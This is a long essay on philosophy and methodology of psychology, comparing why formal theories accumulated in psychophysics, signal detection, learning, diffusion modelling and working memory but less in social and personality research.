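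The theory describes people's answers but does not by itself explain how they arrive at them. In 2005, Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck proposed a possible mechanism based on the diffusion model, whose formula for accuracy has the same form as the theory's equation. If the drift rate is θ − b and the noise is set at 1, then a is the boundary separation. An item would therefore separate people more sharply when they think about it more carefully before answering.

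Social psychology has formal work on attitudes. In *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (2016), Jonas Dalege and colleagues treat an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and actions that pull one another into agreement. They borrow the mathematics from a physical model of magnets. In the simplest case, with two equally popular beliefs and a connection of strength w, a person's beliefs agree with probability

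1/(1 + e^(−2w)).

In the model, two evaluations joined by a connection of strength w agree with a probability of 73% when w is 0.5 and 88% when w is 1. In larger networks, strong connections produce attitudes that are consistently positive or consistently negative, and the model implies that such attitudes predict behaviour better. Dalege and colleagues found support for this in 2017 using surveys from American presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. Attitudes to candidates predicted votes best in the years with the most strongly connected networks. The prediction was still only about direction, but it was derived from the model's equations.

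Experimental psychologists have also collected effects. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, criticised this practice in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), his commentary on papers at a symposium on visual information processing. He admired the individual papers but doubted that they were contributing to a cumulative understanding. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that they used to organise them, such as whether people process things one at a time or all at once. He expected another thirty years of the same work to produce perhaps a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, but to settle few of the existing questions.

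Newell feared disputes like the long one over decay and interference. Half a century later, Gigerenzer made a similar complaint about theories that divide the mind into two systems, which he regards as lists of vague opposites. Newell's remedy was to build complete models of how people do a task, or a single program that could do many tasks. Some of the effects he listed did become useful for building models. For example, models of memory now have to reproduce people's better recall of the last items in a list. Experimental psychologists could therefore collect effects without a theory and build one later. A few social psychologists have started to do the same, so both fields now include effect-driven work and model building.

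### The case for effect-driven research

Defenders of effect-driven research can point out that theories need something to explain. Eronen and Bringmann themselves give the example of Charles Darwin, who spent years gathering observations of birds, fossils and selective breeding before he published a theory of evolution. Similarly, Kamin found blocking before Rescorla and Wagner had an equation for it. But blocking was worth explaining because it contradicted existing theories, and many effects in social psychology don't contradict any particular theory. Social psychologists also still disagree about when ego depletion occurs, after more than 25 years of work on it.

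Sometimes the direction of an effect is all that matters. Douglas Mook made this argument in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), using Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys. The monkeys clung to a cloth "mother" instead of the wire one that fed them. This was strong evidence against the theory that infants become attached to whoever provides food, and Harlow did not need to predict how many hours the monkeys would cling. The direction was enough because the theory clearly implied the opposite result.

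Effect-driven research can also answer practical questions. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits while they ran. The most effective one offered a small reward for returning after a missed workout. A gym can use that programme without knowing why it works. But judges asked to forecast the results failed to predict which programmes would work best, so a gym with a new idea would have to run another trial.

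Gigerenzer rejects the last defence, that social psychology is too young for precise predictions. He replies that psychology is well over a century old and that precise predictions do not require a grand theory. His example is the rule that people who recognise only one of two cities will choose that one as the larger.

Suppose that this rule is right 80% of the time, that people who recognise both cities are right 60% of the time, and that people who recognise neither have to guess. Someone who recognises half of the cities will face one familiar and one unfamiliar city in about half of the pairs, two familiar ones in a quarter and two unfamiliar ones in a quarter. Their expected score is

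(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.675,

or about 68%. Someone who recognises every city can never use the rule and will get only 60%. The theory therefore predicts when knowing less will help, and by how much. It also explains an odd result from one of Gigerenzer's colleagues, who found that German students scored better on American cities than on German ones.

Self-control and attitudes may not allow predictions as exact as those in this example, since willpower is much harder to measure than the number of cities a person recognises. But the field's age is a poor reason not to attempt them. Haeffel argues that a theory only has to be a specific guess that can turn out to be wrong. Researchers on ego depletion could start by predicting how performance will fall as the first task gets longer, then vary its length from 5 to 40 minutes.

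## Whether the difference lies in the subject matter or in measurement

Hearing may be easier to study than self-control. It is also easier to measure, and an experimenter can test the same listener hundreds of times. Any of these differences could explain why some areas of psychology built lasting formal theories, but they are hard to separate because they tend to occur together.

### Simpler subject matter

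One explanation is that the successful areas chose easier problems:

1. Researchers can build on a theory only if they have stable phenomena for it to explain, concepts they can define and measure, and a way to find out what causes what.
2. They can get all of these when they study how people detect tones or how rats learn about shocks.
3. They mostly cannot when they study self-control, attitudes or personality.
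4. The subject matter therefore explains why theory accumulated in some areas and not in others.

Meehl's 20 difficulties support the claim about self-control and personality. For example, nobody knows how to divide behaviour into natural units, chance events can change a person's life, people respond to what a situation means to them, and ethics rules out many informative experiments. A study of faint tones avoids most of these problems, and in a conditioning experiment the experimenter controls much of the rat's history. But some of the difficulties, such as differences between individuals, affect every area.

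Eronen and Bringmann describe three obstacles that correspond to the requirements in the first premise. The first is psychology's lack of robust phenomena. Astronomers, by contrast, had centuries of reliable observations of the planets, and Ptolemy's theory lasted so long partly because it was very hard to find another that fitted those observations as well. The second is doubtful concepts. A 1996 review found more than 30 concepts related to perceived control alone.

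The third obstacle is that psychologists can rarely change one mental state at a time. To test whether a feeling of lost control impairs performance, an experimenter would have to change that feeling without also changing motivation, attention or anxiety, which nobody can do at present. Eronen and Bringmann call interventions that change several states at once "fat-handed". They exempt experiments that manipulate external things such as sights and sounds, since an experimenter can add 2 g to a weight without changing anything else.

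Tests of the diffusion model fit this distinction well. Changing the stimulus mostly affects the intended parameter, but asking people to be careful, which is an attempt to change their state of mind, often affects other parameters as well as the one for caution.

*Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) also blames the complexity of human behaviour rather than research practices. It argues that psychological concepts have many parts, so any one measure captures only some of them. Its main examples are attitudes, autism and evidence accumulation. However, evidence accumulation is the central idea of the diffusion model, so complex concepts can apparently still support formal theory.

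The best objection to this explanation is that the diffusion model has also worked on a social question. In a common laboratory task, a man appears in a street scene holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and participants press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot". When they have 630 milliseconds to respond, they tend to shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. When they have 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to show up in response times instead. Psychologists had usually analysed the task with signal detection theory and concluded that people set a lower criterion for shooting Black men. But that theory does not predict response times, so it cannot explain why the bias shifts from errors to response times.

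In the diffusion model, people could be "trigger happy", starting closer to the "Shoot" boundary when the man is Black, or they could treat race as evidence, which would change the drift rate. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) compared these possibilities in four data sets from 318 white students. The starting point was never closer to "Shoot" for Black men, but race affected the drift rate in all four data sets. In two, evidence for shooting accumulated faster when an armed man was Black. In the third, evidence against shooting accumulated more slowly when an unarmed man was Black, and in the fourth, both happened.

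Some invented drift rates show how one bias can produce both patterns. Suppose the drift rate toward the correct response is always 0.5 lower for one group of men than for the other. With the noise set at 1 and an unbiased starting point, the formulas for the diffusion model give:

| Time limit | Boundary separation | Drift rates | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 18% and 12% | 0.21 and 0.19 seconds |
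| Longer | 1.4 | 2.5 and 3.0 | 2.9% and 1.5% | 0.26 and 0.23 seconds |

With more time, the gap in error rates shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 1.5, while the gap in decision times grows from 0.02 to 0.04 seconds. The boundary separations are close to Pleskac and colleagues' estimates. They also found higher drift rates when people had more time, so the time limit affected more than caution.

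A defender of the subject-matter explanation can reply that the experimenters first turned a social question into a quick choice between two buttons, much like judging which way dots are moving. In the model, race affects the drift rate, but the model does not predict the size of the effect or explain how a stereotype produces it. Pleskac and colleagues could not tell whether people treated race itself as evidence or interpreted the object differently because of race.

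The results were also least consistent where the experiment depended most on what a scene meant to people. Dangerous-looking neighbourhoods affected boundary separation in one study, raised drift rates toward the correct response in a second, and shifted drift rates toward shooting unarmed men in a third. Even the main result was modest, since across all four data sets race changed the drift rate for armed men by 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.51), and the interval for unarmed men included zero. The participants were students in no danger, although *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac) has since extended the approach to the effects of police experience.

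The reply supports only part of the explanation. Formal theory can address social questions, but researchers may have to find a simple task that captures each question, and they may not have one for self-control or personality.

### Measurement and the thermometer

Subjects can also look simple because researchers have learned to measure them. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), an essay on Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, describes what scientists needed before they could express temperature as a number, including fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and a way to compare different instruments.

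Suppose an experimenter marks the height of the liquid in a tube at 0 degrees in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks evenly. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. Even divisions are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, so at most one of the three can be right. To find out which, if any, the experimenter would need to know the true temperatures, which would require a thermometer they already trusted.

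Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. *The experimental psychology behind coordination* (Padovani, 2026) compares it to the problem of construct validity in psychology, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* (Kellen et al., 2021) argues that observations alone can never determine how a hidden quantity relates to a visible one, and that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists overlook this.

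Physicists solved the problem gradually. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed, and found that air thermometers agreed best. According to NYU's notes, he did not show that air expands evenly, so his thermometers could have agreed and all been wrong. But they were good enough to help physicists develop thermodynamics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used that theory to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, which let physicists correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration".

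Applied to psychology, the argument is:

1. Researchers cannot test a law about a hidden quantity without a rule that links it to something they can observe.
2. Observation alone cannot establish that rule.
3. Researchers can still make progress if they start with a rough measure, use it to build a theory, and use the theory to correct the measure.
4. The successful areas did this, with the help of stimuli that they could already measure in grams, seconds or numbers of items. Researchers who rely on questionnaires mostly have not.
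5. Theory therefore accumulated where psychologists could measure.

Signal detection theory is an example of the third step. Researchers needed the theory to separate ability from willingness to respond, and they replaced d′ with d_a when ROC curves contradicted one of the assumptions behind d′. Engineers have had to separate quantities in the same way. Padovani describes a 1919 memo in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, then working for a radio company, objected to two definitions of an amplifier's strength because they measured the amplifier and the receiver together.

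Questionnaires rarely go through such corrections. Eronen and Bringmann cite a review of a leading journal of social and personality psychology in which most of the articles sampled gave no evidence that their measures were valid. Researchers more often report reliability, which is easier to calculate, but a scale can give consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing. Eronen and Bringmann also discuss depression, where different scales often cover different symptoms and two people can have the diagnosis without sharing a symptom. The concept of depression is hard to revise because doctors and insurers depend on it.

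The choice of measure also depends on theory. Oude Maatman gives the example of stress, which researchers can define as a bodily state or a feeling. Levels of the hormone cortisol might measure one well and the other poorly.

Smith and Little (2018) point out in *Small is beautiful* that weak measures also limit how precise a theory can be. Suppose three people score 2, 4 and 8 on an anxiety scale that can only rank them. The scores 1, 2 and 3 would rank them equally well. The second gap is twice as large as the first in the original scores but equal to it in the new ones, so no experiment with this scale could test a theory about the sizes of the gaps.

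The main weakness in the measurement explanation is that physical units do not solve the coordination problem. Even when researchers measure a stimulus precisely, critics still dispute whether sensations have amounts. In conditioning experiments, researchers can measure the shock exactly, but not the strength of the association it produces. Experimenters can also time an ego-depletion task to the second, but this has not produced a cumulative theory.

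Physical units help when a theory predicts how an outcome changes with the quantity measured. Weber's law predicts the just-noticeable difference at 1,000 g from the one at 100 g. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that each further pairing with shock will strengthen the association less than the one before. The resource theory of willpower makes no such prediction about how the length of a task matters. Measurement can also depend on theory. Psychologists needed a theory of decisions to calculate d′, just as physicists needed a theory of heat to perfect the thermometer. The measurement explanation is therefore more convincing if it treats measurement and theory as having developed together.

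### Hundreds of trials from each person

After the replication failures of the 2010s, many psychologists called for larger samples of participants. Smith and Little defend studies that collect a great many trials from a few people. Their defence suggests another explanation:

1. A theory of perception, learning or decisions usually describes a process inside one person.
2. An average over many people can follow a pattern that none of them follows.
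3. Researchers therefore need enough data from each person to test the theory on that person.
4. Researchers in the successful areas often collected hundreds of trials from each person, while most social psychologists collect a few responses from each of many people.
5. The successful areas could therefore find and test laws that other areas would have missed.

The best-known example of a misleading average comes from learning. Suppose 100 rats learn to fear a tone, each in one sudden step. Each time the tone is paired with a shock, a rat that has not yet learned has a 30% chance of going from no fear (0) to full fear (100). The table compares these rats with the Rescorla-Wagner model at a learning rate of 0.3.

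| Pairings | Rats at 0 | Rats at 100 | Average fear | Rescorla-Wagner prediction for every rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 34 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 10 | 3 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

The average rises smoothly and matches the model at every point, but no rat learns gradually. A researcher who looked only at the averages would draw the wrong conclusion about all 100 rats. Smith and Little also cite work on how the available options influence people's choices. Theorists had tried to explain three such influences with one model, but the three occurred together only in group averages, not in any one person.

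Averaging is not always harmful. Smith and Little report that when researchers fit the diffusion model to averaged response-time distributions, the results usually agree fairly well with the average of the individual fits. When there are few trials per person, averaged data can give better estimates. Researchers can only find out whether averaging is harmful in a particular case by checking individuals.

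If each person provides enough data for a separate test, a study of four people is four experiments. To show the benefit, Smith and Little simulated an experiment on whether two manipulations affect separate stages of a task. If the stages follow one another, the delays that the manipulations cause should add up. Four simulated people each completed 400 trials in each of four conditions, and for some or all of them the delays did not add up. Analysing each person separately detected this more than 90% of the time. A standard group analysis did about as well when all four people showed the effect, but its success rate fell to about 30% when any of them did not.

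This partly answers the warning in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* that small studies usually miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. That warning applies when the goal is to estimate the average effect in a population, and matters less when each person's data are precise and the theory is about individuals. But four people cannot show how common a pattern is, and Smith and Little recommend larger samples for that purpose.

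A more serious objection is that the number of trials an experimenter can run on each person may depend on the subject matter. Experimenters can play someone 400 faint tones because hearing one barely changes how the person hears the next, but they cannot make a hungry person resist chocolate cookies 400 times and treat each time as a separate test. Smith and Little accept this limit and recommend large samples when measuring something changes it. They also say that small samples and good theory are not necessarily connected.

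Still, researchers have some choice about whether to use large samples or study one person at a time. Smith and Little cite a count of articles in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* that found none using a large sample in 1916 and more than half using one in 1951. Topics also changed over those years, but it is unlikely that so many became impossible to study one person at a time.

Newer statistical methods have also reduced the number of trials researchers need. Studies with the diffusion model often use more than 2,000 trials per person in each condition, while Pleskac and colleagues had between 80 and 320 per person in total. They could use so few because they estimated everyone's parameters together, so each person's data helped to estimate the others'. This method pulls individual estimates toward the group average, and it can mislead if researchers make the wrong assumption about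 how people differ. It also relies on a model that earlier researchers had tested with far more data per person.

### How well the explanations fit the five areas

Psychophysics fits all three explanations, so it is the least useful case for choosing between them. Its tasks are simple, its stimuli have physical units, and observers can repeat a task thousands of times.

Signal detection theory began with equally simple tasks but also works for recognising words, reading brain scans and judging arguments. None of these tasks requires measuring the stimulus on a physical scale. The experimenter only has to know the right answer on each trial, such as whether a word was on the list participants studied. An attitude questionnaire has no right answers, which may matter more than its lack of physical units.

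Simpler subject matter is the most plausible explanation for the Rescorla-Wagner model's success, because experimenters can control what an animal experiences. The emphasis on individuals explains it poorly, since the main tests compare group averages. Nobody can repeat a blocking experiment 400 times on the same rat, because an animal that has learned about a cue cannot start again. The model's support comes mostly from the direction of differences between groups, so it could succeed even if individual animals learned in sudden steps.

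The diffusion model's success depended most on measurement and repeated trials. Response times have physical units, and researchers need many response times to see the shape of their distribution. The decisions it models are simple only in that they are quick, as the shooting task shows.

Working memory fits none of the three explanations well. The subject is not especially simple, because people rehearse, group items and use what they already know. It does have the robust phenomena that Eronen and Bringmann find lacking elsewhere. They also praise memory research for refining its concepts by distinguishing several kinds of memory, which Ebbinghaus had treated as a single thing. Yet these advantages have not produced a theory that most researchers accept.

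Measurement explains only part of the difference. Experimenters can count the items they present, but people store "chunks", groups of items remembered as a unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 may be four chunks for one person and one chunk, the year 1945, for another. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* quotes an estimate that groups of adults average about 3 to 5 chunks, while individuals range from 2 to 6. To count chunks, researchers need a theory of how people form them, so the coordination problem returns even though the items themselves are easy to count.

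Smith and Little include working memory among the areas where researchers test detailed models on individuals. But collecting more trials would not have settled the dispute among Logie, Cowan, and Barrouillet and Camos, because their groups already agreed on the results and disagreed about the theories.

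## Whether the difference lies in how theories are stated and tested

The three groups in the working memory collaboration could not always say which predictions their own theories required. Researchers using signal detection theory or the diffusion model usually could, so a failed prediction taught them something. So another possible explanation for why theory accumulated in some areas is that researchers there stated their theories precisely enough to test them.

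### Predictions that a theory requires and predictions that it suggests

Oberauer and Lewandowsky's 2019 paper makes this argument with a probability calculation. In what they call theory-testing research, a theory implies that an effect must occur. SIMPLE, for example, implies that people will recall a list less well after a longer delay. In discovery-oriented research, a theory implies only that effects of some general kind exist. Their example is embodiment priming, the idea that bodily sensations and movements activate related concepts and so influence judgments. Researchers reported that people who briefly held a hot drink judged a stranger to be "warmer", and that people who turned kitchen rolls clockwise scored higher on openness to experience. Others repeated both experiments and didn't find the effects. But the theory doesn't specify which movements activate which concepts, so its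 supporters can look for such effects in other experiments.

In both cases, Oberauer and Lewandowsky assume that the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and that an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is no effect. In the discovery-oriented case, they also assume that a predicted effect has a 10% chance of being real if the theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. On average, 6 of 100 predicted effects are real. Experiments will detect about 5 of those 6, but will also give positive results for about 5 of the 94 that aren't real. So only about half of the positive results are true.

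In the theory-testing case, the predicted effect is certain to be real if the theory is true and has a 20% chance of being real if the theory is false. Of 100 predicted effects, 60 are now real. Experiments will detect 48 of these and give false positives for 2 of the other 40, so 48 of the 50 positive results are correct.

The same assumptions determine how much each result should change a researcher's confidence in the theory, which starts at 50%:

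| | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results that are true | About 5 of 10 | 48 of 50 |
| Confidence in the theory after a positive result | 66% | 80% |
| Confidence in the theory after a negative result | 48% | 20% |

A negative result barely affects confidence in embodiment priming, so researchers can reasonably ignore it and try another experiment. If many do, the theory will accumulate positive results without ever seriously failing.

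Stricter statistics would solve only part of this problem. If researchers lowered the false-positive rate to 0.5% and tested about 70% more people to compensate, about 91% of positive results would be true in the discovery-oriented case. But a negative result would still leave confidence in the theory at 48%. Preregistration doesn't strengthen the link between theory and prediction either, because if a theory only suggests a prediction, recording it in advance doesn't make it follow from the theory.

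The calculation also compares two ways to follow up a first positive result: replicating it or testing a new prediction. In the theory-testing case, a successful replication raises confidence in the theory to 83%, while confirming a different prediction raises it to 94%. In the discovery-oriented case, replication is slightly better, at 81% against 79%. Researchers with a strong theory can therefore spend more of their time extending it.

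Vague predictions also become easier to confirm as experiments improve. Gigerenzer attributes this point to a 1967 paper by Meehl, who contrasted psychology with physics. Suppose two groups differ by 0.05 standard deviations for some reason unrelated to the theory. With 50 people in each group, researchers will find a significant difference about 6% of the time. With 10,000 in each, they will find one about 94% of the time, and a theory that predicts only "a difference" will pass. A theory that predicts a difference of 0.30 will almost certainly fail with the larger groups.

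### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Oberauer and Lewandowsky chose their probabilities to illustrate the argument, not to estimate how often psychologists are right. The 50% chance that a theory is true is particularly questionable. Klaus Fiedler had objected in 2017 that any one formal model is unlikely to be true, because it makes many specific assumptions that all have to be correct.

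Theory-testing research keeps its advantage if the chance is only 5%. The proportion of positive results that are true then falls from 96% to 83% for theory-testing research and from about 50% to 28% for discovery-oriented research.

Rival theories often make the same prediction, so an effect can be likely even if each theory that predicts it is unlikely to be true. Oberauer and Lewandowsky make this argument in reply to Fiedler, but it doesn't cover the risky predictions that Meehl wanted, which would probably fail if the theory were false. Suppose a theory has a 5% chance of being true, and the effect it predicts has only a 2% chance of being real if the theory is false. Then only 54% of positive results reflect real effects, hardly more than in the original example of embodiment priming. But a positive result raises confidence in the theory from 5% to 39%, compared with 17% for the safer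 prediction. Positive results for risky predictions are therefore stronger evidence for a theory, but researchers have more reason to replicate them.

### What researchers learn by writing a theory down

Writing a theory as equations or code is one way to find out what it requires. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2021 that it also forces researchers to record their assumptions. Their example is a choice between two 12-inch pizzas and one 18-inch pizza. Many people expect the two smaller pizzas to contain more food, but their combined area is about 226 square inches, while the larger pizza's is about 254. Calculating the areas corrects the intuition and exposes the assumption that the pizzas are equally thick.

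Psychologists' intuitions about their theories can be wrong too. Some theorists assumed that people protect decaying memories by rehearsing them. Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated this in 2015 and concluded that rehearsal would not work as those theorists supposed.

A formal theory can contain arbitrary assumptions, but they are easier to find. In one resource model of visual working memory, people divide a fixed number of units among the objects they are remembering. Each unit records an object imprecisely, and averaging several units reduces the error. Sensitivity (d′) therefore falls with the square root of the number of objects. If d′ is 3 for one object, it should be 1.5 for four.

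Some later models replaced the square root, an exponent of 0.5, with an exponent estimated from the data. This improved the fit, but the exponent no longer followed from the idea of shared units. In 2018, Philip Smith and colleagues showed that exponents above 0.5 would follow if people divided the units unequally. They could look for this explanation because the original model had predicted an exact value.

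### Shepard's law of generalisation

In *If Mathematical Psychology Did Not Exist We Might Need to Invent It* (2021), Danielle Navarro disputes the common claim that psychology has no theories that can support cumulative science. Her counterexample is Roger Shepard's 1987 law of generalisation. Generalisation means responding to something new based on experience with something similar, as when a bird that has eaten a good worm tries another like it.

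The more two stimuli differ physically, the less animals and people generalise from one to the other, but the shape of this decline varies between stimuli and species. Shepard replaced physical differences with psychological distances, which are small for stimuli that are easily confused. The curves then had the same exponential shape:

g(d) = e^(−d/k),

where g is the tendency to generalise, d is the psychological distance and k sets how quickly the tendency falls.

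He also derived this curve from the problem the learner faces. Suppose that good worms occupy a range of width s on some scale, such as colour, and that the worm the bird ate could have come from anywhere in the range. A worm at distance d from the first is also good with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. If the range is 2 units wide, this probability falls in a straight line to 0.5 at a distance of 1 and zero at 2. But the bird doesn't know the width, so it should average this probability over the possible widths. For one plausible distribution of widths, with a mean of 2 units, the result is exactly e^(−d), which is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at 2. Many other distributions give nearly the same shape.

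Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, extended the derivation to learners who have seen several examples. Suppose that two healthy patients have hormone levels of 60 and 70, and a doctor wants to know whether 80 is also healthy. If the patients are a random sample and the doctor has no idea how wide the healthy range is, a simple version of the theory gives a probability of 50%. If three more healthy patients have levels between 60 and 70, the probability falls to about 6%, because a wide range would probably have produced more varied levels. Shepard's original theory could not explain this drop, since it dealt with only one example.

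Tenenbaum and Griffiths also showed that their framework includes a version of Amos Tversky's model of similarity, which compares the features that objects share and which psychologists had considered the main alternative to Shepard's. *The generalized universal law of generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) extended Shepard's law to complicated stimuli that don't fit neatly into a psychological space. It defined the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns one into the other.

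Shepard's curve also appears in SIMPLE, a model of memory in which the similarity of two memories falls exponentially with the difference between the logarithms of their ages. This is equivalent to dividing the smaller age by the larger and raising the result to a power, c. For memories 1 and 2 seconds old, with c = 4, both (1/2)^4 and e^(−4 × ln 2) give about 0.06.

Navarro's example shows that rewriting an old theory can produce new predictions. But theorists can also make a theory more general without making it more accurate. *Is Generalization General?* tested whether people generalise the same way when predicting outcomes as when learning categories, and found differences that Shepard's law alone does not predict. In *theories, Theories, and explanations in Mathematical Psychology*, Colin Allen argues that mathematical psychologists, including Navarro, have not worked out what they mean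 by "explanation".

### Oude Maatman's case against relying on formal models

The exponential law also shows how different processes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two people fear a tone that came before a shock, and both show 14% as much fear of a slightly different tone as of the original. One may notice the difference clearly but generalise widely (d = 2, k = 1), while the other barely notices it but generalises narrowly (d = 1, k = 0.5). *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* warns that researchers must rule out other mechanisms before they can identify the true one.

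For Oude Maatman, this is half of the theory crisis. The other half is that researchers can blame a failure on auxiliary assumptions. The argument against treating formal modelling as the solution is:

1. A test is informative if few rival theories predict the same result, and if few auxiliary assumptions could take the blame for a failure.
2. Formal models can make precise predictions that few rivals share, but testing them requires precise and valid measures.
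3. To develop such measures and rule out other influences, researchers need to know what their concepts refer to in the world. Equations describe how variables are related but don't provide this knowledge.
4. Careful verbal theorising can provide it, and can also produce risky predictions.
5. Formal modelling is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to solve the theory crisis.

Oude Maatman's examples of risky predictions that don't depend on a mathematical model of an effect's size include the structure of DNA and a verbal theory's prediction of a whole pattern of increases and decreases across conditions. Oude Maatman accepts that modelling is useful, especially for theories too complicated to reason through unaided, but thinks it can make matters worse if researchers focus on the equations and neglect their measures.

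Oberauer and Lewandowsky's calculation shows how much auxiliary assumptions matter. They assumed that the effect is certain if the theory is true. If the auxiliary assumptions instead hold only half the time, and the effect is otherwise no more likely than if the theory were false, a true theory would produce the effect 60% of the time. A negative result would then lower confidence in the theory from 50% to 38%, rather than to 20%.

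Defenders of formal modelling can accept much of this. Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys refuted a theory without using any equations, so mathematics isn't always necessary. Oberauer and Lewandowsky don't regard it as sufficient either, because a model with enough free parameters can fit many different results. They recommend using parameter estimates from one experiment to constrain the model in the next.

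Their best reply is to the third premise. Researchers calculated d′ for decades without knowing what the observer's evidence was in the brain. Rescorla and Wagner didn't know what associative strength was either, but they could still derive overexpectation from their equation. Neuroscientists later used a descendant of that equation to interpret the firing of dopamine neurons. In these cases, a formal theory helped researchers find out what its terms might refer to.

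The third premise is more convincing for social and personality psychology. A precise equation for willpower would have been hard to test in the ego-depletion experiments, because researchers disagreed about whether the first task had depleted anyone. They needed a better measure as well as a better theory. The five areas therefore support the claim that formalising a theory can help researchers improve their concepts, but only if they can test the result. This is a weaker claim than the strongest one made by either side.

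### Explaining capacities instead of effects

Some philosophers and psychologists think the problem begins with what researchers try to explain. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins contrasts explaining how a system works with showing that its behaviour fits general laws. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) build on this work to argue that psychologists should explain capacities, such as the ability to learn a language or recognise a face, and that effects matter mainly as evidence about how people exercise those capacities. For example, calling people's slowness on the Stroop task "the Stroop effect" does not explain it.

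Cummins illustrates the distinction with two machines that multiply. One multiplies digit by digit, as children learn to do on paper, while the other adds the same number repeatedly. The second machine takes about twice as long to calculate 24 × N as 12 × N, because it does twice as many additions. The first takes about the same time for both, because 12 and 24 have the same number of digits. These timings can help a researcher work out which method a machine uses. But a researcher who catalogued the timings without knowing that the machines multiply would have trouble explaining them.

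Van Rooij and Baggio therefore recommend first describing precisely what a capacity takes in and what it produces, and then asking which procedures could turn one into the other. They compare building a theory from a collection of effects to writing a novel by collecting sentences from random strings of letters, because most possible effects will be irrelevant.

Several of the successful theories fit this recommendation. Signal detection theory starts from the problem of telling signals from noise, and the diffusion model starts from the problem of deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Shepard's derivation starts from the question of what a learner should infer about a new stimulus.

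Psychophysics fits less well. *they myth of psychological laws*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, follows Cummins in treating the Weber-Fechner law as an effect that needs an explanation. Psychologists discovered and used the law long before they had the efficient-coding account of why it might hold, so collecting an effect first did not prevent them from building a theory.

Self-control is also a capacity, and ego depletion was a theory of how people exercise it. Baumeister's account lacked a precise description of what the capacity does, such as how much effort a person will devote to a task given its length and reward. Van Rooij and Baggio think social psychologists could provide such descriptions. In their example of belief revision, a person starts with a network of beliefs and receives information that conflicts with some of them. The theory specifies which beliefs the person should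 change to keep the network as consistent as possible. If this approach is useful because it is precise, then choosing capacities over effects is one way of producing theories that make definite predictions, rather than a separate explanation for the success of the five areas.

### Borrowing mathematics from statistics and engineering

Psychologists borrowed some of their mathematics. Gigerenzer (1991) argues in *From Tools to Theories* that they often turned their tools for analysing data into theories of how the mind works. Signal detection theory is a clear example. In the statistical method of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, a researcher chooses between two hypotheses by setting a criterion that balances two kinds of error. In signal detection theory, an observer sets a similar criterion to decide whether noisy evidence contains a signal.

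Borrowing from statistics gave psychologists results that had already been proved, such as the efficiency of Wald's test. The diffusion model's inventors therefore started with a well-understood process and could concentrate on where people departed from it. Before Fechner used the normal distribution, astronomers had used it to describe errors in judging the positions of stars.

Familiarity with statistical inference may also have made psychologists more willing to accept such theories. Before 1950, Stevens and other leading psychologists rejected the idea that people act like statisticians when they perceive the world. The idea became much more popular after psychologists had begun to use statistical inference routinely in their own work.

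But borrowed mathematics was neither necessary nor sufficient for cumulative formal theory. Rescorla and Wagner built on earlier models of learning, though their equation was equivalent to a rule used in engineering. In 1967, the social psychologist Harold Kelley borrowed the analysis of variance, a method for working out how much different factors contribute to a result, and used it as a theory of how people explain behaviour. If Ann laughs at a comedian, according to Kelley, an observer would ask whether other people laugh too, whether Ann laughs at other comedians, and whether she laughs at this one every time. The theory was influential, but it didn't turn social psychology as a whole into a field of formal models. Factor analysis also didn't give personality psychologists a theory of what produces behaviour.

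Gigerenzer's argument is about where theories come from. Researchers can get a good or a bad theory from a familiar tool, and they still have to test it against alternatives.

### Comparing the possible causes

The table compares the features that might explain why theory accumulated. It leaves out the four tests of accumulation, because they define the success that needs explaining.

| Feature | Psycho-physics | Signal detection | Rescorla-Wagner | Diffusion model | Working memory | Social and personality research | Shared by all five? |
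|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks that experimenters control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Formal theories that researchers test and revise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with several rivals | A few | Yes |
| Theories that explain a capacity | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Only in part |
| Reliable main findings | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Better in personality than in social research | No |
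| Predictions of size as well as direction | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Formal models only | Rarely | No |
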